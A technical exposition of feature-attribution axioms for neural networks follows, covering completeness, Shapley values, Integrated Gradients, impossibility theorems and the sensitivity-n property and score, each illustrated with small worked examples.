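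Also, even if attributions can be added, the sum for a group of features doesn't necessarily equal the effect of removing that group, as the stronger rule of sensitivity-n requires.

### Singling out one method

The mathematical argument for completeness is that, with a few other axioms, it leaves only one possible method. In the best-known theorem of this kind, Shapley's, the input and baseline are fixed and the other axioms are linearity, dummy and symmetry. Symmetry requires equal attributions for two features that have the same effect whatever other features are present.

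In the running example, linearity lets us attribute x₁ and 4·x₂·x₃ separately and add the results. In x₁, features 2 and 3 have no effect, so dummy gives them 0 and completeness gives feature 1 the full 1. In 4·x₂·x₃, feature 1 gets 0 by dummy. Features 2 and 3 have the same effect, so symmetry makes their attributions equal and completeness makes them 2 each. The sum, (1, 2, 2), is the only attribution vector that satisfies all four axioms. The same steps work for any model, because its outputs on all the groups of features can be written as a sum of terms like these, each nonzero only if every feature in some group is present.

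If completeness is not required, methods other than Shapley values also satisfy the remaining axioms. One is the Banzhaf value, also from game theory, which averages a feature's effect over all sets of other features with equal weights. For the product x₁·x₂·x₃ at (1, 1, 1), a feature has an effect only if both others are present, which is one set out of four. Each feature therefore gets 1/4, and the attributions sum to 0.75 for an output of 1. Shapley values give each feature 1/3. Lundberg and Lee also derive Shapley values, but from completeness, missingness (an absent feature gets 0) and consistency. Consistency means that a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature's effect grows or stays the same, whatever other features are present.

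Shapley's theorem uses only the outputs at points where each feature has either its input value or its baseline value. Most models also accept values in between, and Integrated Gradients uses them. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn illustrate the difference with x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ at (2, 2), with a zero baseline. Shapley values give each feature half of the total, because removing either one brings the output to 0. Integrated Gradients gives 100/101 of the total to x₁ and 1/101 to x₂, in proportion to their exponents. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split naive, but the exponents don't matter to someone who only wants to know what happens if a feature is missing.

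Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that Integrated Gradients is unique too. They first stated that only path methods, which add up slopes along a path from the baseline to the input, satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. (Implementation invariance means that two networks computing the same function get the same attributions.) They then argued that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that treats symmetric features equally.

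Lundstrom and colleagues found that the proposition is false. It relies on Friedman's 2004 theorem about dividing a project's cost among its participants. In that setting, extra demand never lowers the cost, so no one's share is negative. A neural network's output can fall as an input increases, so its attributions must be allowed to be negative, which permits paths that double back.

For example, take x₁·x₂ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline and a path that first goes once around the unit square, raising x₁ to 1, raising x₂ to 1, lowering x₁ to 0 and lowering x₂ to 0. Raising x₂ adds 1 to the output, which counts for feature 2, and lowering x₁ subtracts 1, which counts against feature 1. The other two moves don't change the output. The path then raises x₁ and x₂ to 1 in that order, which gives feature 2 another 1. The attributions are (−1, 2). They are complete, and the method satisfies the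 other three axioms, but feature 1 gets a negative attribution although raising it never lowers the output in the square.

Lundstrom and colleagues repair the proposition by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which says that no attribution may be negative if the output never falls as the features move from their baseline values towards their input values. The only methods left are then averages over monotone paths, on which no feature moves back towards its baseline. This family is still large and includes Integrated Gradients, which uses one straight path, and Shapley values, which average the N! paths that switch one feature at a time.

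Singling out Integrated Gradients takes further axioms, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove several versions of the theorem. They use these axioms:

- **Affine scale invariance.** Attributions don't change when a feature's units do, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius.
- **Symmetry-preserving.** If swapping two features never changes the output, and they have the same input value and the same baseline value, their attributions are equal.
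- **Proportionality.** If the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, each attribution is proportional to the feature's value.
- **Symmetric monotonicity.** If one feature's slope is never greater than another's between the baseline and the input, its attribution per unit of movement is not greater either. The two slopes may belong to different models. A feature that has not moved gets 0.

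| Axioms required in addition to completeness | Methods that satisfy them |
|---|---|
| Linearity, dummy, symmetry, for features that are either present or absent | Shapley values |
| Linearity, dummy, non-decreasing positivity | All averages over monotone paths |
| The same three, plus a single path, symmetry-preserving, affine scale invariance | Integrated Gradients |
| Linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | Integrated Gradients |
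| Linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | Integrated Gradients |

For networks with ReLUs, the last row requires either adding non-decreasing positivity or using a version of symmetric monotonicity that compares small finite changes instead of slopes. The third row requires affine scale invariance because, as Lerma and Lucas showed, symmetry-preserving alone is too weak. A path method can follow the straight line whenever two features share the same starting value and the same ending value, and take a different path otherwise.

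Another theorem requires completeness only implicitly. It assumes that the method divides products of powers as in the x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ example, and that its attributions for increasingly accurate polynomial approximations of a smooth function converge to those for the function. The first assumption includes completeness, since the shares 100/101 and 1/101 add up to 1.

All these theorems apply only where Integrated Gradients is defined. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the two features are equal everywhere on the straight-line path. The function has no gradient at those points, so Integrated Gradients is undefined.

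The strength of the uniqueness argument depends on how convincing the extra axioms are. Take max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 3) at (1, 3), which outputs 1. Integrated Gradients gives (0.25, 0.75), as proportionality requires. Shapley values give (0.5, 0.5), because removing either feature brings the output to 0. Proportionality is reasonable for investors who put money into the same fund. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it looks less sensible for machine learning, where x₁ might be a temperature and x₂ an age. They doubt that a single best attribution method exists and recommend using the less common axioms to identify situations that suit Integrated Gradients. Completeness appears in the theorems for both methods, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

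### Complete attributions and behaviour near the input

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that completeness conflicts with a property they call weak dependence. The property concerns piecewise linear models, such as ReLU networks, which compute w·x + b on each piece, with weights w and a constant b specific to that piece. Weak dependence requires the attributions to depend only on w and b, so they are the same everywhere on a piece. The plain gradient, w, has this property. Srinivas and Fleuret define completeness more broadly than usual, requiring only that some formula can recover the output, or the output change, from the attributions and the input.

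The proof compares the N + 1 parameters of a linear piece, its N weights and a constant b, with its N attributions. Since there are fewer attributions than parameters, two different pieces must share the same attributions, and no formula can then recover the outputs of both. The argument requires attributions that vary continuously with the weights, because a method could otherwise pack two numbers into one by interleaving their digits. The conflict disappears if the network has no constants, or if the input and the baseline are on the same piece, where b cancels out.

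Srinivas and Fleuret demonstrate the consequence with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives (x₁, x₂) attributions of (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5), (4, 4) at (2, 2) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). Srinivas and Fleuret find it counter-intuitive that the ranking of the features reverses even though the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂ at all three points.

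Whether this is a defect depends on which question the attribution is meant to answer. Most of the path from the baseline to (1.5, 1.5) lies where x₂ has the larger slope, so x₂ contributed more of the output. As in the investment example, how much a feature contributed is a separate question from how strongly the output would respond to a change in it. By the theorem, one list of N numbers can't answer both questions in general.

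Srinivas and Fleuret's own solution, "full-gradients", satisfies both properties by giving attributions to the network's constants as well as its features. In a ReLU network, each feature and each constant gets its value times its slope, and these attributions sum exactly to the output. For 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2, the feature gets 0, the constant outside the ReLU gets 1 and the one inside gets 0. Full-gradients need no baseline, but in this example they attribute the whole prediction to a constant in the network and none of it to the input. To draw a heat map, Srinivas and Fleuret have to merge the constants' attributions into it, and the merged map can no longer satisfy both properties.

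In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a result about what users can infer from attributions when they want to know how a model behaves near an input. In algorithmic recourse, for example, a rejected loan applicant asks whether raising a certain feature would raise the score. A developer looking for spurious features asks whether the model responds to something it should ignore.

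The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linearity here is a weak requirement that only concerns additive models. If the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's attribution must come from its own function. Completeness then forces the attribution of feature i to be fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ), which depends on the function's values at two points and not on its shape around xᵢ. The following four functions of one feature, with the input at 1 and the baseline at 0, show the problem:

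| Output as x goes from 0 to 1 | Attribution | Slope at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rises to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls to 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Rises to 1 at x = 0.5, then stays there | 1 | 0 |
| Rises to 1 at x = 0.5, then falls to 0 | 0 | −2 |

An attribution of 1 doesn't show whether the output would rise, fall or stay the same if x increased a little, and an attribution of 0 doesn't show that the model ignores the feature.

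Bilodeau and colleagues express this as a comparison with random guessing. Suppose a rule uses the attributions to answer a yes-or-no question about the model's behaviour near the input. By their theorem, the rule's rate of correct answers on the worst model for which the answer is "yes", plus its rate on the worst model for which the answer is "no", is at most 1. Guessing "yes" with probability p, without looking at the model, already achieves p + (1 − p) = 1.

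The construction requires a class of models rich enough that behaviour near the input doesn't restrict behaviour further away, a condition neural networks easily satisfy. It also requires a baseline outside the region the user is asking about. If we move the baseline in the table from 0 to 0.9, the attributions become 0.1, −0.2, 0 and −0.2, each with the same sign as the slope.

The theorem shows that users have no guarantee of being able to infer a model's nearby behaviour from attributions that meet its two requirements. Integrated Gradients and SHAP meet both, so Sarpong and Commey are wrong to describe the theorem as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, making disagreement between methods unavoidable. This misunderstanding is common. The theorem is also a worst-case result. For a particular trained network, attributions may well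 agree with the slopes much of the time, but users can't tell when from the attributions alone.

Completeness is only partly responsible for these failures. Occlusion-1 is not complete in general, but it fails in the same way because it gives the same attributions as the complete methods for all four functions in the table. The failures come from comparing the input with a distant baseline, which all of these methods do. Defenders of SHAP and Integrated Gradients can reasonably say that these methods correctly divide up the change from a baseline, as they were designed to do. The objection still applies to anyone who reads a large positive attribution as advice to increase the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first define their task and then query the model directly. For instance, the loan applicant's question can be answered by running the model again with the feature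 raised.

### Giving up the axiom

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) goes further and drops completeness. It first shows that completeness needs a baseline. If attributions had to sum to f(x) itself, a model that always outputs 7 would produce a contradiction. The model ignores every feature, so the dummy axiom requires every attribution to be 0, but the attributions must also sum to 7. LRP's conservation rule has no baseline, and it avoids the contradiction only because the network's constants absorb some of the relevance.

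With a baseline the axioms are consistent, but Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider them too restrictive. They prove that for a smooth model with inputs between 0 and 1, any method that satisfies completeness, dummy and linearity gives the slopes at a chosen point times (x − x′), plus a remainder. If the attributions also change by at most L times the largest change in the model's output, the remainder is at most

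L · N · M / 2

where M measures how strongly the model curves. For a linear model M is 0, and every such method reduces to Gradient × Input when the baseline is zero. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest that known problems with Gradient × Input, such as its tendency to highlight edges in pictures, may therefore carry over to all these methods.

This is a weak reason to reject completeness because the bound is loose. In the running example, N is 3 and M is 4, so the bound is 6L. Completeness alone requires L to be at least 2/√3, or about 1.15, which makes the bound at least 6.9, more than the entire output change of 5. For ReLU networks, Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose a smooth approximation, but M grows without limit as the approximation gets closer, because it has to bend more sharply at the kinks. The condition on L also excludes Integrated Gradients. In the sine example, its attributions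 reach 10 while the output stays within 0.01 of zero, and a faster sine would make them arbitrarily large.

Their alternative keeps linearity and adds a continuity condition. They choose attributions for the simplest functions, which are 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, and build up the attributions for other models by adding boxes. One natural choice gives each feature the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the others vary uniformly between 0 and 1. In the running example this gives (2, 2.5, 2.5), which sums to 7 for an output of 5. Adding 2 to the model's output raises every attribution by 2, and a feature that the model ignores gets the model's average output instead of 0. The framework allows other choices for the boxes, which could give different numbers. In this example, without completeness and dummy, a zero no longer means "no contribution" and the attributions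 no longer add up to a meaningful total.

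## Sensitivity-n, the same rule for every group of n features

Taimeskhanov and Garreau dropped completeness because they found it too restrictive. Sensitivity-n extends it instead. Completeness compares one sum of attributions, over all the features, with one removal effect, and sensitivity-n makes the same comparison for every group of n features. An attribution vector satisfies sensitivity-n if

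Σ_{i in S} φᵢ = D(S) for every group S of exactly n features

where D(S) is the drop in output when the features in S take their baseline values. The number n can be anything from 1 to N. Sensitivity-N is completeness, because the only group of N features is the whole input. On an invoice, completeness would check the grand total, and sensitivity-n would check the subtotal of every possible selection of n items.

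### Two heat maps of a handwritten zero

Ancona and colleagues arrived at the rule after two methods gave different results. They trained a small network with sigmoid activations on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and used both methods to explain its score for a picture of a zero. Integrated Gradients gave high attributions to the empty space in the middle of the digit, and Occlusion-1 did not. Most people would prefer the Integrated Gradients map, because it is less scattered and an empty middle is a good reason to read a digit as a zero. Ancona and colleagues distrusted this preference, because people tend to favour explanations that match their own expectations over ones that match what the network does.

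Ancona and colleagues removed pixels one at a time, starting with the highest attributions, and recorded the score. Removing pixels in the order given by Occlusion-1 changed the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the Integrated Gradients ranking had the larger effect. They suggest that the pixels in the middle are redundant, so that removing any one matters little but the score drops once several are gone. They conclude that Occlusion-1 better explains each feature in isolation and that Integrated Gradients better captures the effect of many features together.

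This comparison uses only one picture, and its start favours Occlusion-1. Occlusion-1 ranks pixels by the drop that removing each one causes, so no other ranking can produce a bigger drop with its first pixel. The result also depends on the baseline. Removing a pixel set it to 0, which was halfway between background and stroke in these pictures, so a removed background pixel became grey, and removing the middle of the digit zero partly filled it in. With the background value as the baseline, both methods would have given the empty middle an attribution of exactly 0.

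The experiment also uses only the order of the attributions and tests only one sequence of growing groups per method, whereas sensitivity-n uses their values and covers every group of a given size.

### Other meanings of "sensitivity"

Sundararajan and colleagues had already used the word "sensitivity" for two axioms. Sensitivity(a), which they derive from completeness, requires a non-zero attribution for a feature if changing it alone changed the output. Sensitivity(b), the dummy axiom, requires a zero attribution for a feature that the model ignores. Both axioms concern only whether an attribution is zero. Sensitivity-1 implies both because it sets φᵢ to D({i}), which is non-zero in the first case and zero in the second.

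Other authors use "sensitivity" to mean instability. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) defines max-sensitivity as the largest change in the attribution vector when the input moves by at most a small distance r. Lower is better, so a method that returns the same vector for every input gets a perfect score of 0, which Yeh and colleagues recognise as vacuous. Unlike sensitivity-n, which compares one explanation with the model's output, max-sensitivity compares explanations only with each other.

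*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) defines top-k sensitivity, also called comprehensiveness, as the effect on the prediction of removing the k features with the highest attributions. It is measured on one group of features per input, and a high value means that those features were critical to the prediction.

The full name "sensitivity-n" refers both to the exact property and to a correlation between summed attributions and output changes. Murphy and Shrestha (2026) report the correlation in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* and describe it as a test of "signed additive consistency". *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) explains that the correlation is used because no method satisfies the exact property for every n. It is clearer to reserve "sensitivity-n" for the property and to call the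 correlation the sensitivity-n score.

### What each n demands

For a given n, each group of n features gives one equation in the N unknown attributions. At n = N there is only one equation, and infinitely many attribution vectors satisfy it. At n = 1 there are N equations, φᵢ = D({i}), which define Occlusion-1.

For any n from 1 to N − 1, at most one vector can comply. To see why, take two features i and j and any n − 1 other features T. The groups T ∪ {i} and T ∪ {j} differ by one member, so subtracting their equations leaves

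φᵢ − φⱼ = D(T ∪ {i}) − D(T ∪ {j})

This fixes the difference between any two attributions. The equation for any one group of n features then fixes their overall level, so at most one set of attributions can satisfy all the equations. The argument fails at n = N because no feature remains outside the group to swap in. The result is a special case of a theorem by Gottlieb, discussed in *Shadows and intersections* (2008), about tables of zeros and ones that record which small sets lie inside which larger ones.

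Completeness singles out a method only when combined with several other axioms, but each smaller n determines the attributions by itself, if a solution exists. In the running example, x₁ + 4·x₂·x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, removing {1, 2} or {1, 3} lowers the output by 5, and removing {2, 3} lowers it by 4. Replacing feature 1 with feature 2 in the pair {1, 3} reduces the effect from 5 to 4, so φ₁ = φ₂ + 1. Replacing feature 2 with feature 3 in the pair {1, 2} leaves the effect at 5, so φ₂ = φ₃. Since φ₁ + φ₂ = 5, the only solution is (3, 2, 2). The table compares it with two vectors from earlier methods.

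| Attributions | Sums for {1}, {2}, {3} | Sums for {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} | Sum for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Removal effects* | *1, 4, 4* | *5, 5, 4* | *5* |
| (1, 4, 4), Occlusion-1 | 1, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 8 | 9 |
| (3, 2, 2) | 3, 2, 2 | 5, 5, 4 | 7 |
| (1, 2, 2), Integrated Gradients and Shapley values | 1, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 4 | 5 |

Each vector satisfies sensitivity-n for exactly one value of n. The middle one also shows that passing for a single n is weak evidence of a good attribution. Removing feature 1 lowers the output by 1 regardless of which other features are missing, yet sensitivity-2 requires its attribution to be 3.

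Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree in the last row, but the features may still interact. Sun and Sundararajan (2011) prove in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* that the two methods coincide whenever the function is a sum of products, with each feature appearing at most once in a product, plus any functions of a single feature. Such a function can contain many interactions.

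The case n = N − 1 always has a solution because there are again N groups, each leaving one feature in place. The solution gives each feature the rise it produces alone from the baseline, plus a constant shared by all features. In the running example, the rises are 1, 0 and 0, and the constant is 2.

Between 2 and N − 2 there are more equations than unknowns. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 attributions but about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels. With four features, the equations for pairs can already contradict each other. Take

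f = x₁·x₂ + x₃·x₄

with all features at 1 and a zero baseline. Removing {1, 2} or {3, 4} lowers the output by 1, and removing any other pair lowers it by 2. Next to feature 2, swapping feature 3 for feature 1 reduces the effect from 2 to 1, so φ₁ − φ₃ must be −1. Next to feature 4, the same swap raises the effect from 1 to 2, so φ₁ − φ₃ must be 1. No attribution vector satisfies sensitivity-2 for this model.

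### Why linear models pass

Ancona and colleagues prove that the five methods they compared (Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, ε-LRP, DeepLIFT and Occlusion-1) satisfy sensitivity-n for all n if and only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task.

One direction is simple because, on a linear model with a zero baseline, all five methods return each feature's coefficient times its value. Setting a group of features to zero removes exactly that group's terms from the output, so for every group the attributions sum to the change in output.

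For the other direction, they argue that a nonlinear model must have two features i and j whose joint removal effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Sensitivity-1 requires φᵢ = D({i}) and φⱼ = D({j}), and sensitivity-2 requires φᵢ + φⱼ = D({i, j}), so the attributions can't satisfy both.

This second half never uses how any of the five methods works. It relies only on each feature having one number, so it applies equally to Shapley values and to methods that nobody has invented yet. Ancona and colleagues give the same intuition, that N numbers leave too few degrees of freedom to represent interactions. (Explanations that also assign numbers to groups of features have more.)

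The argument needs two corrections, because a model can be nonlinear without interactions and an interaction may appear only among three or more features. The corrected claim is that some attribution vector satisfies sensitivity-n for every n at a given input and baseline exactly when the model is additive there. This is because only Occlusion-1 satisfies sensitivity-1, and the remaining equations then require every D(S) to equal the sum of the separate effects D({i}), which is the definition of additivity.

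Another way to picture this is to give every feature a switch zᵢ, which is 1 when the feature has its input value and 0 when it has its baseline value. Additivity means that the output is

f(x′) + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_N z_N

for all 2^N settings of the switches, and completeness requires this only when all switches are on or all are off. The model must be linear in the switches, but it can be as curved as it likes between a feature's two values.

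### Which methods pass on additive models

The model f = x₁² + x₂ is nonlinear, but at (3, 1) with a zero baseline, feature 1 contributes 9 and feature 2 contributes 1, whether or not the other feature is removed. Occlusion-1, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all give (9, 1), which satisfies sensitivity-1 and sensitivity-2. Gradient × Input gives (18, 1), because it multiplies the input 3 by the slope of x₁² at 3, which is 6. The original result's condition that the model be linear is therefore nearly right for Gradient × Input, which satisfies sensitivity-n for every n at every input only if the model is a sum of one-feature functions that are each a straight line on either side of zero, as |x| is.

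The three methods that pass here also pass for every sum of one-feature functions. Sun and Sundararajan call such a sum additively separable. Occlusion-1 directly measures the change in each feature's own function, and the axioms behind Integrated Gradients and Shapley values imply the same attributions, as in the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues.

The result also covers SHAP, which averages over the data instead of using one baseline. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that SHAP values recover the one-feature functions of such a model even if the features are correlated, provided the averaging ignores the correlation. If SHAP instead fills in missing features with values that fit the remaining ones, the theorem assumes independent features. They also ran the standard Kernel SHAP software on an additive model they had trained,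 and the SHAP values for the feature they plotted lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

Integrated Gradients can fail sensitivity-n when removal effects are additive at one input and baseline but the function is not a sum of one-feature functions everywhere. An extreme example is 0.01·sin(1000·(x₁ − x₂)) at (1, 1) with a zero baseline. Removing feature 1 lowers the output by about 0.008, removing feature 2 raises it by the same amount, and removing both changes nothing. The removal effects are therefore additive, and Occlusion-1 and Shapley values satisfy sensitivity-n for both values of n. Integrated Gradients gives (10, −10), which satisfies only completeness, because it uses gradients at points between the baseline and the input that are not evaluated when features are removed.

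Real models vary widely in how close they are to additive. Bordt and von Luxburg compared an additive model, boosted trees, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier on four small tabular data sets. The additive model was fairly competitive, although a model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate on the more complex data sets. The nearest-neighbour classifier had very strong interactions and tended to be less accurate than the additive model. Additivity is therefore realistic for some tabular data. Ancona and colleagues also found nearly linear behaviour in a shallow network that classified film reviews. Neither result is strong evidence about large image classifiers.

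### Interactions that no pair reveals

The other correction is that attributions can satisfy sensitivity-1 and sensitivity-2 but fail sensitivity-3. Consider a model that outputs 1 if at least one of three features is on, and suppose all three are on. Removing one or two features changes nothing, but removing all three lowers the output by 1. The attributions (0, 0, 0) are therefore correct for every single feature and every pair, but not for the triple, where they sum to 0 and the removal effect is 1. Ancona and colleagues assume that some pair must violate the rule, and in this example none does.

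The proof still works if it uses the smallest group whose removal effect is not the sum of the separate effects, whatever its size m. Sensitivity-1 and sensitivity-m then cannot both hold. But m can be large. If any one of 50 pixels is enough to keep a score up, removing any group of up to 49 of them has no effect, and someone who tested only small groups would conclude that none of the pixels matters. This is a more extreme form of the mutual backup that Ancona and colleagues suspected in the middle of the digit zero.

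The product x₁·x₂·x₃ behaves in the opposite way. At (1, 1, 1), removing any feature lowers the output to 0, so the interaction shows up in every pair. If we instead add features to the zero baseline, the output stays at 0 until all three are present. A check that only adds features or only removes them can therefore miss interactions that the other would find immediately.

Bordt and von Luxburg study a similar case, a checkerboard in k dimensions whose output depends on the colour of the square. If the data are spread evenly over the board, fewer than k coordinates give no information about the colour, and the whole effect is a single interaction of k features. Using up to a million samples, they could measure this effect precisely in three dimensions. In seven they could reliably detect it, but measuring it precisely would have taken prohibitively many samples, and small samples produced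 spurious lower-order effects. Passing a test on pairs of features is thus weak evidence that a model is additive, and testing larger groups soon requires a very large number of samples.

### How close one vector can come

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) examines how small the errors can be when no attribution vector satisfies all the equations. Its example is a product of d features that are all on, so every group has a removal effect of 1. Giving every feature 1/n satisfies all the equations for a single n, but no vector satisfies them for two different values of n. The paper adds up the absolute errors over all groups and uses linear programming to find the smallest total that any attribution vector can achieve. This total grew exponentially with d for products of 2 to 20 features.

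Much of this growth comes from the number of groups, which also doubles with each added feature. For 10 features, the smallest total error is 251 over 1,023 groups, an average of about 0.25 per group. For 20 features, it is 184,755 over 1,048,575 groups, an average of about 0.18. One vector that achieves the 20-feature minimum gives every feature 1/10. It is exactly right for groups of 10 and nearly right for groups of 9 or 11, the three most common sizes, but it is off by 0.9 for a single feature.

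The best compromise depends on which groups count most. Shapley values are also a compromise of this kind. Sarpong and Commey set out the regression behind Kernel SHAP, whose exact solution is the vector that satisfies completeness and, subject to that, minimises a weighted sum of squared errors over all smaller groups. All groups of size n together have the weight

(N − 1) / (n · (N − n))

In an MNIST picture with 784 pixels, the total weight on all groups of one size is 1 for single pixels and for groups of 783, but about 0.005 for groups of 392. Shapley values therefore put most of their weight on very small and very large groups. In the running example the weights are equal, and the Shapley values, (1, 2, 2), are wrong by 2 for four of the six groups smaller than the whole.

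Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe eight attribution methods as each finding the best linear approximation of the model on its own set of altered inputs. Occlusion uses inputs with one feature altered at a time, while Integrated Gradients matches the model's slopes along the straight line to a zero baseline. They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem, which states that however well an explanation fits the model on one set of inputs, there is another set on which its worst error is at least the distance between the model and the closest linear model. If the model is linear, this distance is 0, so the theorem no longer implies any error.

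The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because its proof finds one input where the explanation does badly and builds a set that contains it. A user might not care about that input. The theorem does support a practical reading of the MNIST experiment, in which neither method was simply better. For someone who wants to know which single entry in a patient's record the prediction depends on, the relevant case is n = 1, where Occlusion-1 is exact. To show what a patch of 400 pixels contributes, the attributions must have the right sum for that patch, but removing the patch and running the model again is a simpler way to get that one number.

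## Sensitivity-n as a measured score

No attribution vector satisfies sensitivity-n for every n unless the model is additive. Ancona and colleagues therefore turned the property into a measurement, the sensitivity-n score, which is the correlation between summed attributions and removal effects. The score is easy to compute for any method and any kind of input, but it is much more lenient than the property, which requires the sums to equal the removal effects.

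### How the score works

For one input and one value of n, the calculation has four steps:

1. Pick 100 groups of n features at random, with every feature equally likely.
2. For each group, add up the attributions of its members.
3. For each group, set its members to their baseline values, run the model and record the removal effect.
4. Compute the Pearson correlation between the 100 sums and the 100 removal effects.

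Ancona and colleagues averaged this correlation over about 1,000 inputs and repeated the procedure for values of n from 1 to about 80% of the features, which gives each method a curve of scores against n. One point on the curve takes 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 runs of the model, but the same runs can be used for every method because removal effects don't depend on the attributions.

The score measures different effects at the two ends of the curve. At n = 1, it compares each attribution with the drop from removing that feature alone, so Occlusion-1 scores 1 by construction. At n = N − 1, each group removes all but one feature, so the score compares each attribution with the rise from adding that feature alone to the baseline. In the running example, x₁ + 4·x₂·x₃, features 2 and 3 have the largest effects when removed from the full input but no effect when added alone to the baseline, so no attribution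 vector can score well at both ends.

### The original experiments

Ancona and colleagues scored their five methods on several networks. For MNIST they trained a fully connected network and a convolutional one, and tried four activation functions. They also used a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs, and a pre-trained Inception V3, a much larger image classifier. For text they trained a shallow fully connected network and an LSTM to tell positive from negative film reviews in the IMDB collection.

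Occlusion-1 scored best for very small groups. Its score fell steadily as n grew in every experiment, though on the simple models it stayed fairly high for medium-sized groups. For larger groups, where interactions between features matter more, Ancona and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or ε-LRP, which are also much faster. These three mostly differed little, except that ε-LRP failed with sigmoid-like activations. On one MNIST network with tanh activations, Gradient × Input followed Occlusion-1 more closely than the other gradient-based methods. This suggests the slope at the input was close to the average slope between zero and the input.

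On Inception V3, all the gradient-based methods often got the sign of a pixel's contribution wrong, and their heat maps were full of fine-grained noise. The methods that looked good on handwritten digits were therefore much less convincing on this network, the only one that resembled a practical image classifier of the time.

The two text models classified reviews with the same accuracy, 87.3%. On the shallow network, all the methods agreed and had the maximum score for almost every n, and Ancona and colleagues concluded that each word contributed to the output independently of its context. On the LSTM, DeepLIFT failed because it counts the products inside the network twice. The methods' agreement on the shallow network therefore came from how that network worked, not from its accuracy.

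Strictly speaking, a perfect score doesn't prove that a model is additive. Take

f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ + 10·x₁x₂x₃

with all features at 1 and a zero baseline. Removing any group also wipes out the product, so every removal effect is 10 plus the ordinary contributions of the group's members. Occlusion-1 and Gradient × Input both give (11, 12, 13), and Integrated Gradients gives about (4.3, 5.3, 6.3). All three methods score exactly 1 at n = 1 and n = 2, although an interaction accounts for 10 of the 16 units of output. An interaction this uniform is unlikely among the words of a film review, so the conclusion about the shallow network is still plausible. But it needs that extra assumption.

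### What the score ignores

The correlation in the last example stays perfect because correlation doesn't depend on scale or offset. If we replace every attribution φᵢ with a·φᵢ + c, where a is positive, the sum for a group of n features becomes a times the old sum plus n·c. All groups at one point on the curve have the same n, so n·c is constant and the score doesn't change.

Anyone can therefore make an attribution vector complete without changing its score at any n. Gradient × Input gives (1, 4, 4) in the running example, which sums to 9 for an output change of 5. Subtracting 4/3 from each attribution gives a complete vector with the same scores. Conversely, adding 0.01 to each of the 784 attributions of an MNIST image raises their total by 7.84 without changing the scores.

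At n = N, where sensitivity-n is the same as completeness, there is no score, because there is only one group and a correlation needs at least two points. The complete vectors also do no better than others elsewhere:

| Attributions in the running example | Sum (output change is 5) | Score at n = 1 | Score at n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 2), Integrated Gradients and Shapley values | 5 | +1 | −1 |
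| (1, 4, 4), Occlusion-1 and Gradient × Input | 9 | +1 | −1 |
| (5, 0, 0), all credit to feature 1 | 5 | −1 | +1 |
| (3, 2, 2), the exact solution for pairs | 7 | −1 | +1 |

The absurd vector (5, 0, 0) is complete and gets a perfect score for pairs, while the sensible vector (1, 2, 2) gets the worst possible one. The scores are this extreme because the example is so small. Three features form only three pairs, and because features 2 and 3 are interchangeable, those pairs give only two distinct points, which always lie on a straight line. With hundreds of features the scores would usually be somewhere in between, but the reversal has the same cause as the gap between the two ends of the curve in larger models.

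Attributions can be wrong even if they satisfy completeness and have a perfect sensitivity-n score. DFKI, a German research centre for AI, lists both kinds of test in its online catalogue of evaluation metrics and suggests the relative gap between the sum of the attributions and the output change as a practical completeness check. For f = 3x₂ + 6x₃ with three features at 1 and a zero baseline, the correct attributions are (0, 3, 6). The vector (2, 3, 4) also sums to 9 and scores 1 at both n = 1 and n = 2, but it gives feature 1 an attribution of 2 although f does not depend on that feature. Completeness fixes only one combination of a and c, so infinitely many wrong vectors still have perfect scores.

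The same weakness undermines one of the original conclusions. Ancona and colleagues argue that some features are negative evidence, meaning they lower the model's output, and that attributions can report this correctly, because signed attributions reached correlations close to 1. But adding a large enough constant to every attribution makes them all positive without changing the correlation, so a high correlation can't show that the signs are right. They have better evidence from a handwritten digit, where removing the pixels with the lowest attributions raised the output. This directly shows that those pixels had been lowering it.

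The score is undefined when either the attribution sums or the removal effects don't vary. The flat vector (5/3, 5/3, 5/3), for example, has the same sum for every pair. Removal effects don't vary if, for example, an output depends on only 50 pixels, any one of which is enough to maintain it, and n is below 50, because at least one of those pixels always remains.

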